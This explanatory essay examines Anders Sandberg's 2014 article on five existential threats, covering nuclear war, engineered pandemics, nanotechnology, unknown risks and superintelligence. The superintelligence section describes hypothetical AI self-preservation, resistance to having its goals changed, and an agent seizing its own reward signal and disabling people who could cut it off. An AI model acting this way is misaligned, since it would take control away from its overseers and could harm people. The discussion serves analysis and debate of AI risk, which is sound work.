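# Anders Sandberg's 2014 article "The five biggest threats to human existence"

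## What does the article say, and how did it spread?

*The five biggest threats to human existence* is a short article by Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at the University of Oxford. It appeared in May 2014 on The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Sandberg lists five threats that could end humanity: nuclear war, a bioengineered pandemic, superintelligence, nanotechnology and "unknown unknowns", which are threats nobody has thought of yet. Superintelligence is an intellect, usually imagined as software, that is far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Nanotechnology here means manufacturing with atomic precision, which does not yet exist in the general form he fears. Several other outlets reprinted the article, including Phys.org, The Ecologist and The Guardian.

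Sandberg came to the subject from outside philosophy. According to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies, his background is in computational neuroscience and mathematical modelling, and he tends to apply quantitative methods to qualitative questions. He does this in the article, giving yearly odds for nuclear war and for natural extinction. He joined Oxford in 2006 to work on the ethics of human enhancement. The University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's staff page, *Anders Sandberg*, lists him at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2007.

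FHI was an Oxford research centre where philosophers worked with computer scientists, mathematicians and economists on the long-term prospects of civilisation. Sandberg (2024) tells its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which he describes as neither unbiased nor complete. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with three years of funding, and it lasted until 16 April 2024. Much of its early work was on human enhancement, but from about 2010 the staff turned towards global catastrophes and artificial intelligence. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and the book became *Superintelligence*, which came out in the same year as Sandberg's article. The Oxford Martin School, which helped to fund FHI, lists the article under a different body, its Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. The difference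 matters little, because Bostrom directed both and they shared premises, according to notes by a grant-maker, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (2014).

The term "existential risk", in the sense used at FHI, goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). His definition, quoted in Moore's popular guide (2016), covers any risk that could destroy all the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction qualifies, and so does a permanent collapse or tyranny that leaves people alive. A global catastrophe, a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, qualifies only if humanity never recovers. Sandberg's article uses a narrower definition, risks that "threaten to wipe out humanity", and nearly everything that follows concerns extinction. One example, swarms of tiny surveillance machines that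 a government might use to keep its population obedient, fits only Bostrom's wider definition, under which an existential disaster need not kill anyone.

### What Sandberg argues

Sandberg begins with people who may live 1,000 or 10,000 years from now. He notes that earlier writers such as Nostradamus and H. G. Wells also thought about the far future, but people in their day could have done little to prevent or cause the end of humanity. Sandberg says people now are in a more privileged position. Their activity shapes the planet, and they are developing technologies that may at least soften natural disasters.

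He then explains why extinction would be worse than the deaths it involves. At a minimum, everyone alive would die and their goals would come to nothing. Sandberg thinks the loss would probably be far greater, because it would include the meaning that past generations created and every future life, along with anything of value those people might have made. The number of future lives could be astronomical. If consciousness or intelligence vanished altogether, there might be no value left anywhere in the universe. His argument depends mostly on the future lives, and he assumes without defending it that it is a loss when people who could have existed never do. Someone who rejects this premise can still regard extinction as the worst disaster, since it kills everyone, but has less reason to treat it as vastly worse than a catastrophe that kills nine people in ten.

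Sandberg partly blames fatalism for people's neglect of threats to human existence despite the stakes, since people have talked about apocalypses for millennia but few have tried to prevent one. He also blames the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event likely when examples come easily to mind and unlikely when they do not. This leads people to overrate the dangers that fill the news and to discount those without precedent, such as human extinction. He concludes that humanity must correct for this if it wants to be around in a million years.

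Sandberg gives several caveats before the list. It is not final, and more risks will presumably turn up. Scientists discovered supervolcanoes only in the early 1970s, and nuclear war was impossible before the Manhattan Project. Some known risks may prove smaller on closer study. Probabilities also change over time, sometimes because people worry about a risk and fix it. He adds that some real hazards, such as gamma ray bursts from distant galaxies, are not worth worrying about because nothing can be done about them. That judgement can change too. Sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics, for example, turned pestilence from an act of God into a matter of public health.

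Sandberg's main worry about nuclear war is nuclear winter, in which soot high in the atmosphere cools and dries the world for years, farming fails across much of it, and billions starve. He thinks a full-scale war between major powers would kill hundreds of millions of people directly, which he says is not enough to make it an existential risk, and that people exaggerate the danger of fallout. He considers natural pandemics unlikely to kill everyone because some people usually have resistance, but notes that people can engineer diseases to be deadlier or more contagious. He rates the present risk of a devastating deliberate release as low and expects it to rise as biotechnology gets better and cheaper.

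Sandberg considers superintelligence dangerous because a very capable system with badly chosen goals would pursue them effectively, and because software might improve itself quickly enough to leave everyone else behind. He does not know whether such a leap is possible. His concern about nanotechnology is cheap, fast weapons production and the unstable arms races that could follow, rather than the well-known "grey goo" scenario, in which self-replicating machines consume everything. The fifth entry starts from the absence of any sign of aliens. This could be because life or intelligence is extremely rare, or because something tends to destroy intelligent species, even those that see it coming. Sandberg adds that people can reason about a threat without knowing what it is, and cites a calculation by the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom that puts one class of risks below one in a billion per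 year.

Sandberg leaves meteors and climate change off his list for different reasons. A meteor could kill everyone, but humanity would have to be very unlucky. He bounds natural risks of this kind with the background extinction rate, the yearly chance that a species dies out from natural causes. If the average mammalian species lasts about a million years, that rate is roughly one in a million per year. He excludes climate change because he thinks it is unlikely to make the entire planet uninhabitable, though it could compound other threats. This is a stricter test than the one he applies to nuclear war. He says nuclear winter would also leave scattered survivors, and it becomes an existential risk only because disease or some other threat might then kill them. He does not explain why this kind of indirect risk is enough to include nuclear war but not climate change.

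### Is the list a ranking?

Sandberg never says that the numbers on his list, from one to five, rank the threats by size, though readers will naturally assume they do. He introduces the entries only as the five threats he considers biggest, and he argues for the position of just one. Near the end, while explaining why he left out meteors, he writes that nuclear war is "still the biggest threat to our continued existence" after 70 years.

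Sandberg offers no comparable support for how he ranks the other four threats. Engineered pandemics are second, although he calls the current risk of a global pandemic from bioterrorism very small. Superintelligence is third, and he describes it as the threat most likely to "either be massive or just a mirage", which would put it at the top or off the list. He says that nobody can judge the likelihood of existential risk from nanotechnology. Threats that no one has thought of can't be ranked against anything, and they may be last simply because they are a leftover category.

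A public question session two weeks earlier suggests a better reading. On 12 May 2014, Sandberg and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), answered questions on Reddit in a session hosted by The Conversation. It reached Reddit's front page, according to FHI. The Conversation's highlights, *From human extinction to super intelligence, two futurists explain*, were out by the next day, the date on Phys.org's copy. In them, Sandberg is asked what poses the greatest threat to humanity. He replies that nuclear war is still the biggest direct threat, that he expects threats from biotechnology to increase in the near future, and that nanotechnology and artificial intelligence might be really risky "further along the line".

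This sequence in time nearly matches the article's order. It helps explain why pandemics come second, which is puzzling if the list ranks present dangers. Cheap DNA synthesis and large databases of pathogens were about to make the risk worse. But on Reddit Sandberg mentions nanotechnology before AI and dates neither, so the session doesn't explain why the article puts AI third and nanotechnology fourth. His answer also leaves out unknown threats. Still, what he wrote fits a list that starts with nuclear war as the current threat and adds the others roughly as they arrive better than it fits a ranking from highest risk to lowest.

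In the session, Sandberg also explains some of the reasoning behind the list. He calls climate change more of a threat to "our way of life than to our lives", but warns that a world under strain from failing harvests or disputes over geoengineering would be more exposed to other risks. He says a nuclear war might have only a 10% or 1% chance of killing everyone, a qualification he does not make in the article's comparison with natural extinction. He also partly withdraws the question of which threat is greatest, saying that the core problem is overconfidence, which leads people into stupid decisions and bad policy. Snyder-Beattie offers an explanation for the neglect of these risks that does not depend on the availability heuristic. He argues that lower existential risk is a public good shared between generations, and that people are bad at accounting for the welfare of those who come later.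 On that view, even someone who judged the odds accurately might spend too little on prevention.

### Reprints and readers

The original came out on or shortly before 29 May 2014. Phys.org, a science news site, ran the full text under that date, and the Oxford Martin School lists it under May 2014. The Ecologist reprinted it on 31 May and wrote in its own introduction that the man-made threats now looked the scariest. The science and science-fiction site io9 ran it as *The 5 Biggest Threats To Human Existence* and credited The Conversation. CityMetric, a site about cities now called City Monitor, kept the numbered headings and the whole argument, and illustrated the entry on superintelligence with a publicity picture from *Terminator 2*. The dates of the io9 and CityMetric copies are uncertain.

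The Guardian's version, *The five biggest threats to human existence* (2014), dated 21 July, differs most from the original. Its text, held by a site that archives changes to news stories, lacks five of the original's paragraphs. Three made up the opening passage on Nostradamus, Wells and the privileged position of people today. A fourth described how little research there was on the safety of superintelligence, even in the 1950s and 1960s, when people confidently expected such machines within a generation. Without it, the superintelligence entry ends with the doubt that the whole risk may be a mirage instead of Sandberg's complaint about neglect. The fifth, on Tegmark and Bostrom, contained the article's only evidence that limits some of the unknown threats. The archived text keeps the threats in the same order but drops the numbers from the headings, which were the plainest hint of a ranking.

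Reprints were central to how The Conversation worked. Other publications could republish its articles for free under a Creative Commons licence, which in this case required credit and prohibited altered versions. The Guardian's cuts would therefore have needed separate permission. Its first version also lacked the credit, which the paper added a day later. The Conversation's *Monthly readership and metrics report* (2014), written for British universities that September, explains that the site asked every republisher to count page views electronically and send back the count, which the site then added to its own figures.

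By this measure, articles commissioned in Britain had just over 3.6 million reads in September 2014. The Conversation's own site recorded just under 1.3 million page views of them, so about two thirds of the reads happened elsewhere, if a page view is the same as a read. The Guardian, The Ecologist, Phys.org and io9 are listed among that month's main republishers. The total counts visits, so someone who opens an article twice is counted twice. It excludes visits to sites that left out the counter, and to sites that rewrote articles instead of copying them, as the popular site IFL Science had just begun to do.

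No read count for Sandberg's article is public. The Conversation showed such figures to authors and universities on a private dashboard, and the monthly total doesn't help estimate this article's count, because the articles highlighted in the report range from under 13,000 reads to more than 300,000. Five days after the Guardian version appeared, a blogger discussed the list item by item in Future and Cosmos' *The 5 Likeliest Roads to Ruin* (2014), agreeing about nuclear war but accepting only some of the five as substantial risks to human existence. Sandberg seems not to have considered the article a landmark, since the description of outreach in his history of FHI mentions the institute's many essays in The Conversation and io9 without singling this one out.

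## How sound are its arguments about nuclear war, pandemics, nanotechnology and unknown threats?

### The odds of a nuclear war

Nuclear war is the only man-made threat on the list for which Sandberg calculates a probability. He counts the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as one event in 69 years and assumes a one in three chance that such a crisis ends in nuclear war. That gives odds of one in 207 a year, which he rounds to one in 200. He says the true figure has changed with international tensions, but he thinks it implausible that it is much lower than one in 1,000 a year.

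Odds like these accumulate over the years. If the annual probability of war stays at p, the probability of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over the 86 years from 2014 to 2100, that is about 35% if the annual probability is one in 200, and about 8% if it is one in 1,000.

Both inputs are rough. Sandberg gives no reason for the one in three, though it matches the low end of President Kennedy's own odds of the crisis ending in war, "somewhere between one out of three and even". The rate of crises is even less certain, because one event in 69 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from one crisis every 12 years to one every 2,700 or so. Sandberg points to a long record of other close calls, which is some reason to dismiss the lowest rates, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of those was to end in war. His figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

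The more serious problem is that Sandberg compares the chance of a nuclear war with the natural extinction rate of one in a million per year, and calls the second "much lower". That rate is the chance that a species dies out, so he should first have multiplied the chance of a nuclear war by the chance that such a war would kill everyone. On Reddit, he had said the comparison would still hold even if that second chance were only 10% or 1%. The table below applies both values, along with a more cautious 0.1%.

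| Chance of nuclear war per year | At least one war, 2014 to 2100 | Yearly extinction risk if 10% of wars kill everyone | If 1% do | If 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 35% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The comparison therefore still holds after this correction, but by a smaller margin. At Sandberg's main estimate, the extinction risk from nuclear war exceeds the natural rate unless fewer than one war in 5,000 would cause extinction. At his lower estimate, the threshold is one in 1,000.

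Even the repaired comparison shows only that nuclear war is a bigger threat than meteors and other natural hazards. Sandberg gives no rate for engineered pandemics, superintelligence or nanotechnology, so the comparison cannot show that nuclear war is a bigger threat than these.

### The natural extinction rate

Sandberg bases his one-in-a-million annual extinction risk on the lifespan of an average mammalian species, but humans are not average mammals. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tested the figure against humanity's own record. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a rate of one in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so they all but rule out any higher rate. At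 one in 87,000 the chance would be one in ten, which is much weaker evidence against that rate. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the same one-in-ten threshold gives a rate of one in 870,000 per year.

These are ceilings, and the true rate could be well below them. As a cross-check, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected estimates from fossil mammals, which reach 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and from other human species, which typically lasted a little under a million years. Sandberg's figure fits both, though it may be too high for a species as numerous and widespread as ours. But the human record alone is not enough to confirm his comparison, because an extinction risk of one in 20,000 from nuclear war is above the ceiling of one in 87,000 but below the near-certain ceiling of one in 14,000.

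Their own comparison with nuclear war is less helpful than it looks because it uses 1962, the worst year on record. They combine Kennedy's odds with a 0.1% chance of extinction and find that the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious ceiling, one in 14,000, and more than 250 times their tightest, the one in 870,000 based on the whole genus. Averaged over Sandberg's 69 years, the same assumptions give a risk of about one in 200,000 a year, which exceeds only the tightest ceiling.

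Survivorship could bias the record, because only a species that survived can look back at it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found that it usually matters little. If the extinction rate had been very high, the few species that produced scientists would mostly have done so early, and so would see a short record behind them. The record becomes uninformative only if intelligent observers need a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which the three authors find implausible.

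A firmer limit is that the method covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. In their literature review, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that a hazard early humans survived might do more damage to a fragile, interconnected civilisation. But modern conditions would have to have multiplied the danger from natural disease at least 14 times, and perhaps 870 times, for it to pose a one in 1,000 risk of extinction per year.

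### Would a nuclear winter kill everyone?

Whether the right figure for extinction is 10%, 1% or 0.1% depends mostly on nuclear winter. The most pessimistic modelling that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite estimates more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. The second estimate starts from a population of 6.7 billion and assumes that countries stop trading food. Most countries could then not supply even the calories people need at rest, though Australia could. A great many people would still survive, so Sandberg's argument also requires disease or something else to kill the survivors.

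Other scientists doubt that the winter would be so severe. According to Ross (2025), *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, researchers largely agree that the whole planet would cool substantially if burning cities put a lot of soot high enough in the atmosphere, but they disagree about how much soot would get there. Rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years.

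A team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a regional war and found that little soot rose that high. Critics objected that the team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, and had left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses into cloud. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the team ran further simulations with more fuel and defended its wind speeds. It agreed that its simulated fires had not become firestorms, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete. It also conceded that the effect of condensation needed more research.

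That concession turned out to be important. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, found that fire plumes need moisture to climb to heights where they alter the climate. A simulation without moisture will therefore tend to keep the soot at low altitudes, even if the rest of it is accurate. Their result doesn't show whether a modern city would burn in a firestorm at all.

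The US Congress requested an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and left out fallout. It traced the effects from detonations through fires, soot, climate and crops to society, and concluded that the uncertainty grows at every step. It found the largest gaps in how the fires would behave and how people would respond. Two of its findings count against the most extreme scenarios. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer reflects the world's stockpiles, and some assumed a country would fire its entire arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee mostly did not say which side's models were more trustworthy.

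Ross thinks institutional interests help to explain the split, since university scientists tend to find severe effects and scientists at the weapons laboratories tend not to. He may be right, but that doesn't show which group is right about the soot. Sandberg wrote in 2014 that the main uncertainty was how the soot would behave, and that there was no good way to estimate this. That is still roughly true. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

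Most specialists who have considered whether a nuclear war would cause human extinction think it would not. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, led a small team that asked whether a hostile AI could exterminate humanity. He reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are too dispersed and the fires could not produce as much ash as the impact that killed the dinosaurs. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also consider direct extinction unlikely, but add that a nuclear war would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats, which is close to Sandberg's own account of how it could lead to extinction. These judgements don't establish a probability. A 10% chance of extinction looks hard to defend and 1%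 is arguable, but judging extinction unlikely doesn't justify an estimate as low as one in 5,000.

### Engineered pandemics

Sandberg's argument about pandemics depends on the difference between natural and designed diseases. Survivors of a natural pandemic pass on some of their resistance to their children, and evolution works against parasites that wipe out their hosts. Sandberg's colleague Snyder-Beattie explained on Reddit that a very lethal disease tends to kill its host before it can spread far, so natural selection trades lethality against infectivity. But someone designing a pathogen need not care whether it survives in the long run, and Snyder-Beattie said no law of physics stops a disease from being both highly lethal and highly infectious.

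The historical record supports Sandberg's claim that natural pandemics are unlikely to threaten human existence. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of humanity. The worst case they give is the Americas after European contact, where by one estimate epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population. People survived even there, but the death toll is a reason not to rely too heavily on natural limits to pandemics. The review's author knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could by itself end the species.

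To support the second half of his argument, Sandberg cites published laboratory work in which scientists made animal diseases more lethal or more contagious. This work shows that people can loosen the natural limits on disease, but not that they could remove them so completely that nobody survives. Sandberg gives no argument that they could.

Sandberg notes that governments have done most of the work on biological weapons, and that they wanted weapons they could control. Small groups with apocalyptic aims do exist, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried biological weapons but had more success with nerve gas. To judge the danger from such groups, he observes that deaths from biological attacks and outbreaks seem to follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. If attacks that kill 1,000 people are a tenth as common as those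 that kill 100, then attacks that kill 10,000 are a tenth as common again. Very large attacks are therefore rare but never negligible, and they can account for most of the expected deaths.

Sandberg concludes from current numbers that the risk of a global pandemic from bioterrorism seems very small. This inference is weak and could err in either direction, because it extrapolates a power law from small events to one many orders of magnitude larger that nobody has seen, and because the data come from attackers with older technology. Sandberg recognises the second problem, since he expects more groups to gain the ability to make diseases worse. He also notes that states have killed far more people with biological weapons than terrorists have, perhaps 400,000 in Japan's wartime programme alone. Overall, he claims that the risk is low and rising, but the power law is evidence only that it is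 low.

More recent assessments mainly concern whether the risk is "rising". ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins say that advances in biology are reducing the cost, expertise and equipment that a dangerous project needs. They list as a separate concern that AI could advance such science faster than people can understand or govern it. They also describe a 2024 call by leading biologists to halt work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built as mirror images of natural life, against which natural defences might fail. Vermeer's team at RAND started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. According to his account in Scientific American, they judged engineered disease a plausible route to extinction, but did not say the same of nuclear war. The main obstacle to extinction by disease was that some communities would isolate themselves.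 A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to restore the species.

These judgements suggest that Sandberg put the two threats in the wrong order if the test is extinction. A nuclear war seems more likely in a given year, but it is easier to see how a designed disease could kill everyone. The same review cites an assessment that extinction from an engineered agent alone is extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

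### Nanotechnology

Sandberg gives little weight to the grey goo scenario, in which self-copying machines consume everything. It is hard to make a machine copy itself, and living things are much better at it. A machine that could consume everything would have to be cleverly designed for that purpose, and anyone who wanted to cause destruction would find easier ways.

Sandberg's main worry about nanotechnology is that atomically precise manufacturing would make arms races faster and less stable. If a government could "print" weapons and the factories to make more, its arsenal could grow exponentially. If a factory could copy itself in a week, a country that started ten weeks before its rival would have about a thousand times the capacity. Ordinary rearmament takes years, which gives the other side time to notice, respond or negotiate. When a short lead could be decisive, each side has a reason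 to strike before the other pulls ahead. Sandberg adds that the technology could produce tiny weapons that seek out particular victims, and could put nuclear weapons within reach of almost anyone.

The arms-race argument is better than the grey goo argument because it needs neither a madman nor a runaway accident. It still assumes self-replication, since the arms race is only this fast if the factories can reproduce themselves. But they could do so under human control and with supplied materials, which is a weaker requirement than machines that gather their own materials from the environment.

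The nanotechnology entry depends on whether atomically precise manufacturing is possible. Future and Cosmos, a blog that responded to the article in 2014, dismissed the idea on the authority of Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. Smalley had raised two objections to the work of Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea in the 1980s. First, Smalley argued that a chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms at once, so a machine that controlled it atom by atom would need many "fingers" in a space about a nanometre wide, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. Second, he argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom would often bond to a finger and the finger couldn't release it.

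Drexler replied in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in the right positions and let ordinary chemistry form the bonds. He pointed to enzymes and to ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in cells, as evidence that devices of this size can assemble things precisely. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can make only the kinds of materials found in living things. Drexler responded that biology proved the principle, and that his own designs were rigid machines that didn't need water.

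Smalley's objections work against a machine that picks up single atoms and places them anywhere. They are less effective against Drexler's actual proposal, but Drexler supported it with calculations and an analogy, not a working machine. Scientists have been able to move individual atoms on a surface since 1989, but that is very far from manufacturing products this way. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins still class atomically precise manufacturing as theorised and undeveloped. Sandberg's admission that nobody can judge how likely this risk is therefore stands, and it leaves him with little basis for calling it one of the five biggest.

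### Unknown threats and the silent sky

Sandberg's last entry, unknown threats, starts from the absence of visible aliens in a galaxy of hundreds of billions of stars. Something must make it very hard for lifeless matter to develop into a visible civilisation, and the economist Robin Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. If the hard step is early, such as the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. If it comes later, nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage is destroyed before it can spread or be noticed. Sandberg notes that a late filter would have to be almost unavoidable, unlike anything else on his list.

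Four years later, Sandberg co-wrote a paper that removed most of the support for this worry. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that the silence is surprising only to people who are overconfident about how common life should be. People generally estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins and the average lifetime of a civilisation, using a single best guess for each.

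"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example to show how single estimates can mislead. It multiplies nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, to get the chance that a star has a civilisation. If every factor is set to the midpoint, 0.1, the product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold about 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10^44. If each factor could instead be anywhere in its range, a few low values are enough to make the product tiny, and the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. The average number of civilisations is the same in both versions, but in the second, a minority of crowded galaxies accounts for much of it.

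The real uncertainties are much larger, especially for the origin of life, where the authors argue that current knowledge leaves open a range of at least 200 orders of magnitude. Using ranges like these, they estimate a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before taking any observations of the sky into account. The absence of visible aliens raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on what one thinks searches would have detected.

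The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is mostly evidence that life is rare. It lowers the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but lowers the median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime by a factor of two at most. Sandberg and colleagues call it "only very weak evidence" about whether humanity will soon go extinct. This conclusion depends on how uncertain we are about the early steps in the development of life. If biologists narrowed that uncertainty to less than about seven orders of magnitude, the lack of alien signals could again be a reason to worry about humanity's future.

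Sandberg's other evidence in this entry is the limit of one in a billion per year, which comes from a 2005 paper by Tegmark and Bostrom. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* considers cosmic disasters that would permanently sterilise a planet, including vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Earth's survival for over four billion years does not show that such disasters are rare, since nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore based their estimate on when Earth formed. If regions of space were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike less than once in a billion years.

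The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that this does not work for most disasters. He pointed out that an asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists. A planet's chance of lasting, say, 5 billion years is therefore the same whenever it formed, so its formation date can't be used to estimate the rate of such disasters. The argument works only for disasters that also ruin places where planets have yet to form, as vacuum decay would. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, in which they thank Kent for spotting loopholes, relies on Earth's age mainly for vacuum decay. For other scenarios it uses the survival of neighbouring planets and old stars, and direct measurements of impacts and stellar explosions.

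The work did have a practical use. According to *Probing the Improbable* (2008), an American particle collider had been running for five years on a safety argument that ignored the survivorship problem before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed and fixed it. But their one-in-a-billion bound has little to do with the threat Sandberg describes. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that become possible only once a species develops certain technologies, and they name nuclear annihilation, engineered microbes and nanotechnology as examples. A filter that destroys civilisations at about our stage would most likely be of that kind.

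## Why does it count superintelligence as a threat, and has the argument held up?

### The argument

Sandberg starts by comparing humans with the other apes. A tiny advantage in solving problems and coordinating in groups put humans ahead, and the other apes' survival now depends on human decisions. He concludes that intelligence gives power, which is why people try so hard to get more of it, with everything from cognition-enhancing drugs to AI software.

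Sandberg sees no reason to think that intelligence makes anything behave well. An intelligent system is good at reaching its goals, so if people set the goals badly, it could pursue disastrous ends very cleverly. Setting them well is hard because human values are diffuse and complicated, and even someone who stated a wish exactly might not see everything it implied.

The rest of the argument is about speed. Software can run faster on faster computers and spread across more of them. Its developers can test different versions, update them while they run and add new algorithms that sharply improve performance. If software became good at making better software, each improvement could speed up the next. This process, now usually called recursive self-improvement, might lead to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine ability. Sandberg thinks such a rise could leave the system, or whoever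 gives it orders, far more powerful than everyone else.

Sandberg does not develop his point about the people who control a superintelligence, but the danger they pose is separate from that of a machine with bad goals. Even a system that obeyed its owners perfectly would give them power over everyone else. This is more likely to end in permanent tyranny than in extinction, so it fits Bostrom's wider definition of existential risk better than the article's own.

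Sandberg also does not explain why a machine with badly set goals would threaten everyone, when it might simply be useless. Bostrom (2012) supplies the missing explanation in *The Superintelligent Will*, which Sandberg links to. He argues that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, an idea he calls instrumental convergence. A system can usually do more towards its goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a future version with a different goal would no longer work towards the present one. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others can trust its promises.

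Sandberg says the risk may be massive or a mirage because he has two doubts. He does not know whether a rapid intelligence explosion is possible, since civilisation as a whole may already be improving itself as fast as it can. He also does not know how dangerous different kinds of superintelligence would be, or which precautions would work. The first doubt weakens the argument less than it seems to, because a superintelligence that arrived slowly could still have bad goals, though people would have more time to notice and correct them.

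### Could a superintelligence ignore true moral rules?

Sandberg's strongest claim by far is that it is possible to prove that certain superintelligent systems would not obey moral rules "even if they were true".

The general idea behind this is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and want to do it. Bostrom cites David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, but his reply doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate, a system might have other, stronger desires. It might also be superb at planning yet lack whatever faculty a full grasp of morality requires.

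The thesis concerns only what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy, whether the goal is bizarre or respects humans. It also does not show how likely a real system is to turn out badly. It removes one reason for confidence, the hope that intelligence will produce morality by itself, but the rest of the case for counting superintelligence as a threat needs other arguments.

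For the proof, Sandberg links to a 2011 post on his own blog about an AI rewarded for making paperclips, with catastrophic results. He based the machine on AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler explanations count for more, and then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across all the programs. No real computer could carry out this calculation, but Sandberg's point follows almost immediately from the definition. AIXI's choices depend only on expected reward, so a true moral rule could affect them only by affecting the reward.

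The paperclips are the weak part of the example. AIXI receives its reward as a signal, and nothing in its definition refers to paperclips. Critics of the post objected that a clever enough version would therefore seize the signal, for instance by disconnecting the printer that makes the paperclips and attaching a device that always reports success. The machine might then ignore the rest of the world, or it might disable everyone who could cut off the signal. Its designers could forbid tampering, but they would have to define tampering precisely, and a superintelligence would look for ways around the definition. They could instead build an agent whose goal is actual paperclips, but they would have to specify what counts as a paperclip in every world the agent can consider.

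This objection refutes the paperclip story but not the claim about morality, since an agent that seizes its own reward is no more moral than one that makes paperclips. However, the proof covers only AIXI, a machine nobody can build, so "provably" is too strong for any other machine. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong, who also worked at FHI, tries to extend the point to machines people could build, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible physically as well as in theory.

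The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a different objection in 2021. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) sets it out and answers it. They argue that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers virtually every domain. The claim that intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. But a system with superhuman general intelligence, they argue, would also be superhuman at ethics, so it could reflect on a terrible goal and give it up. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Believers in AI risk expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off and that killing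 all humans would improve its chances, but not that killing all humans is bad. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary.

Häggström replies that the machine could consider the thought but would have no reason to act on it, because it could judge another goal only by the standard of its present one. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice led to. On his account, both halves of the argument need only instrumental intelligence.

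Sandberg concedes that his argument fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three hold but admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. Even if he were wrong, humans might not be safe. If pleasure were all that mattered morally, a superintelligence might replace people with something that felt more of it per kilogram.

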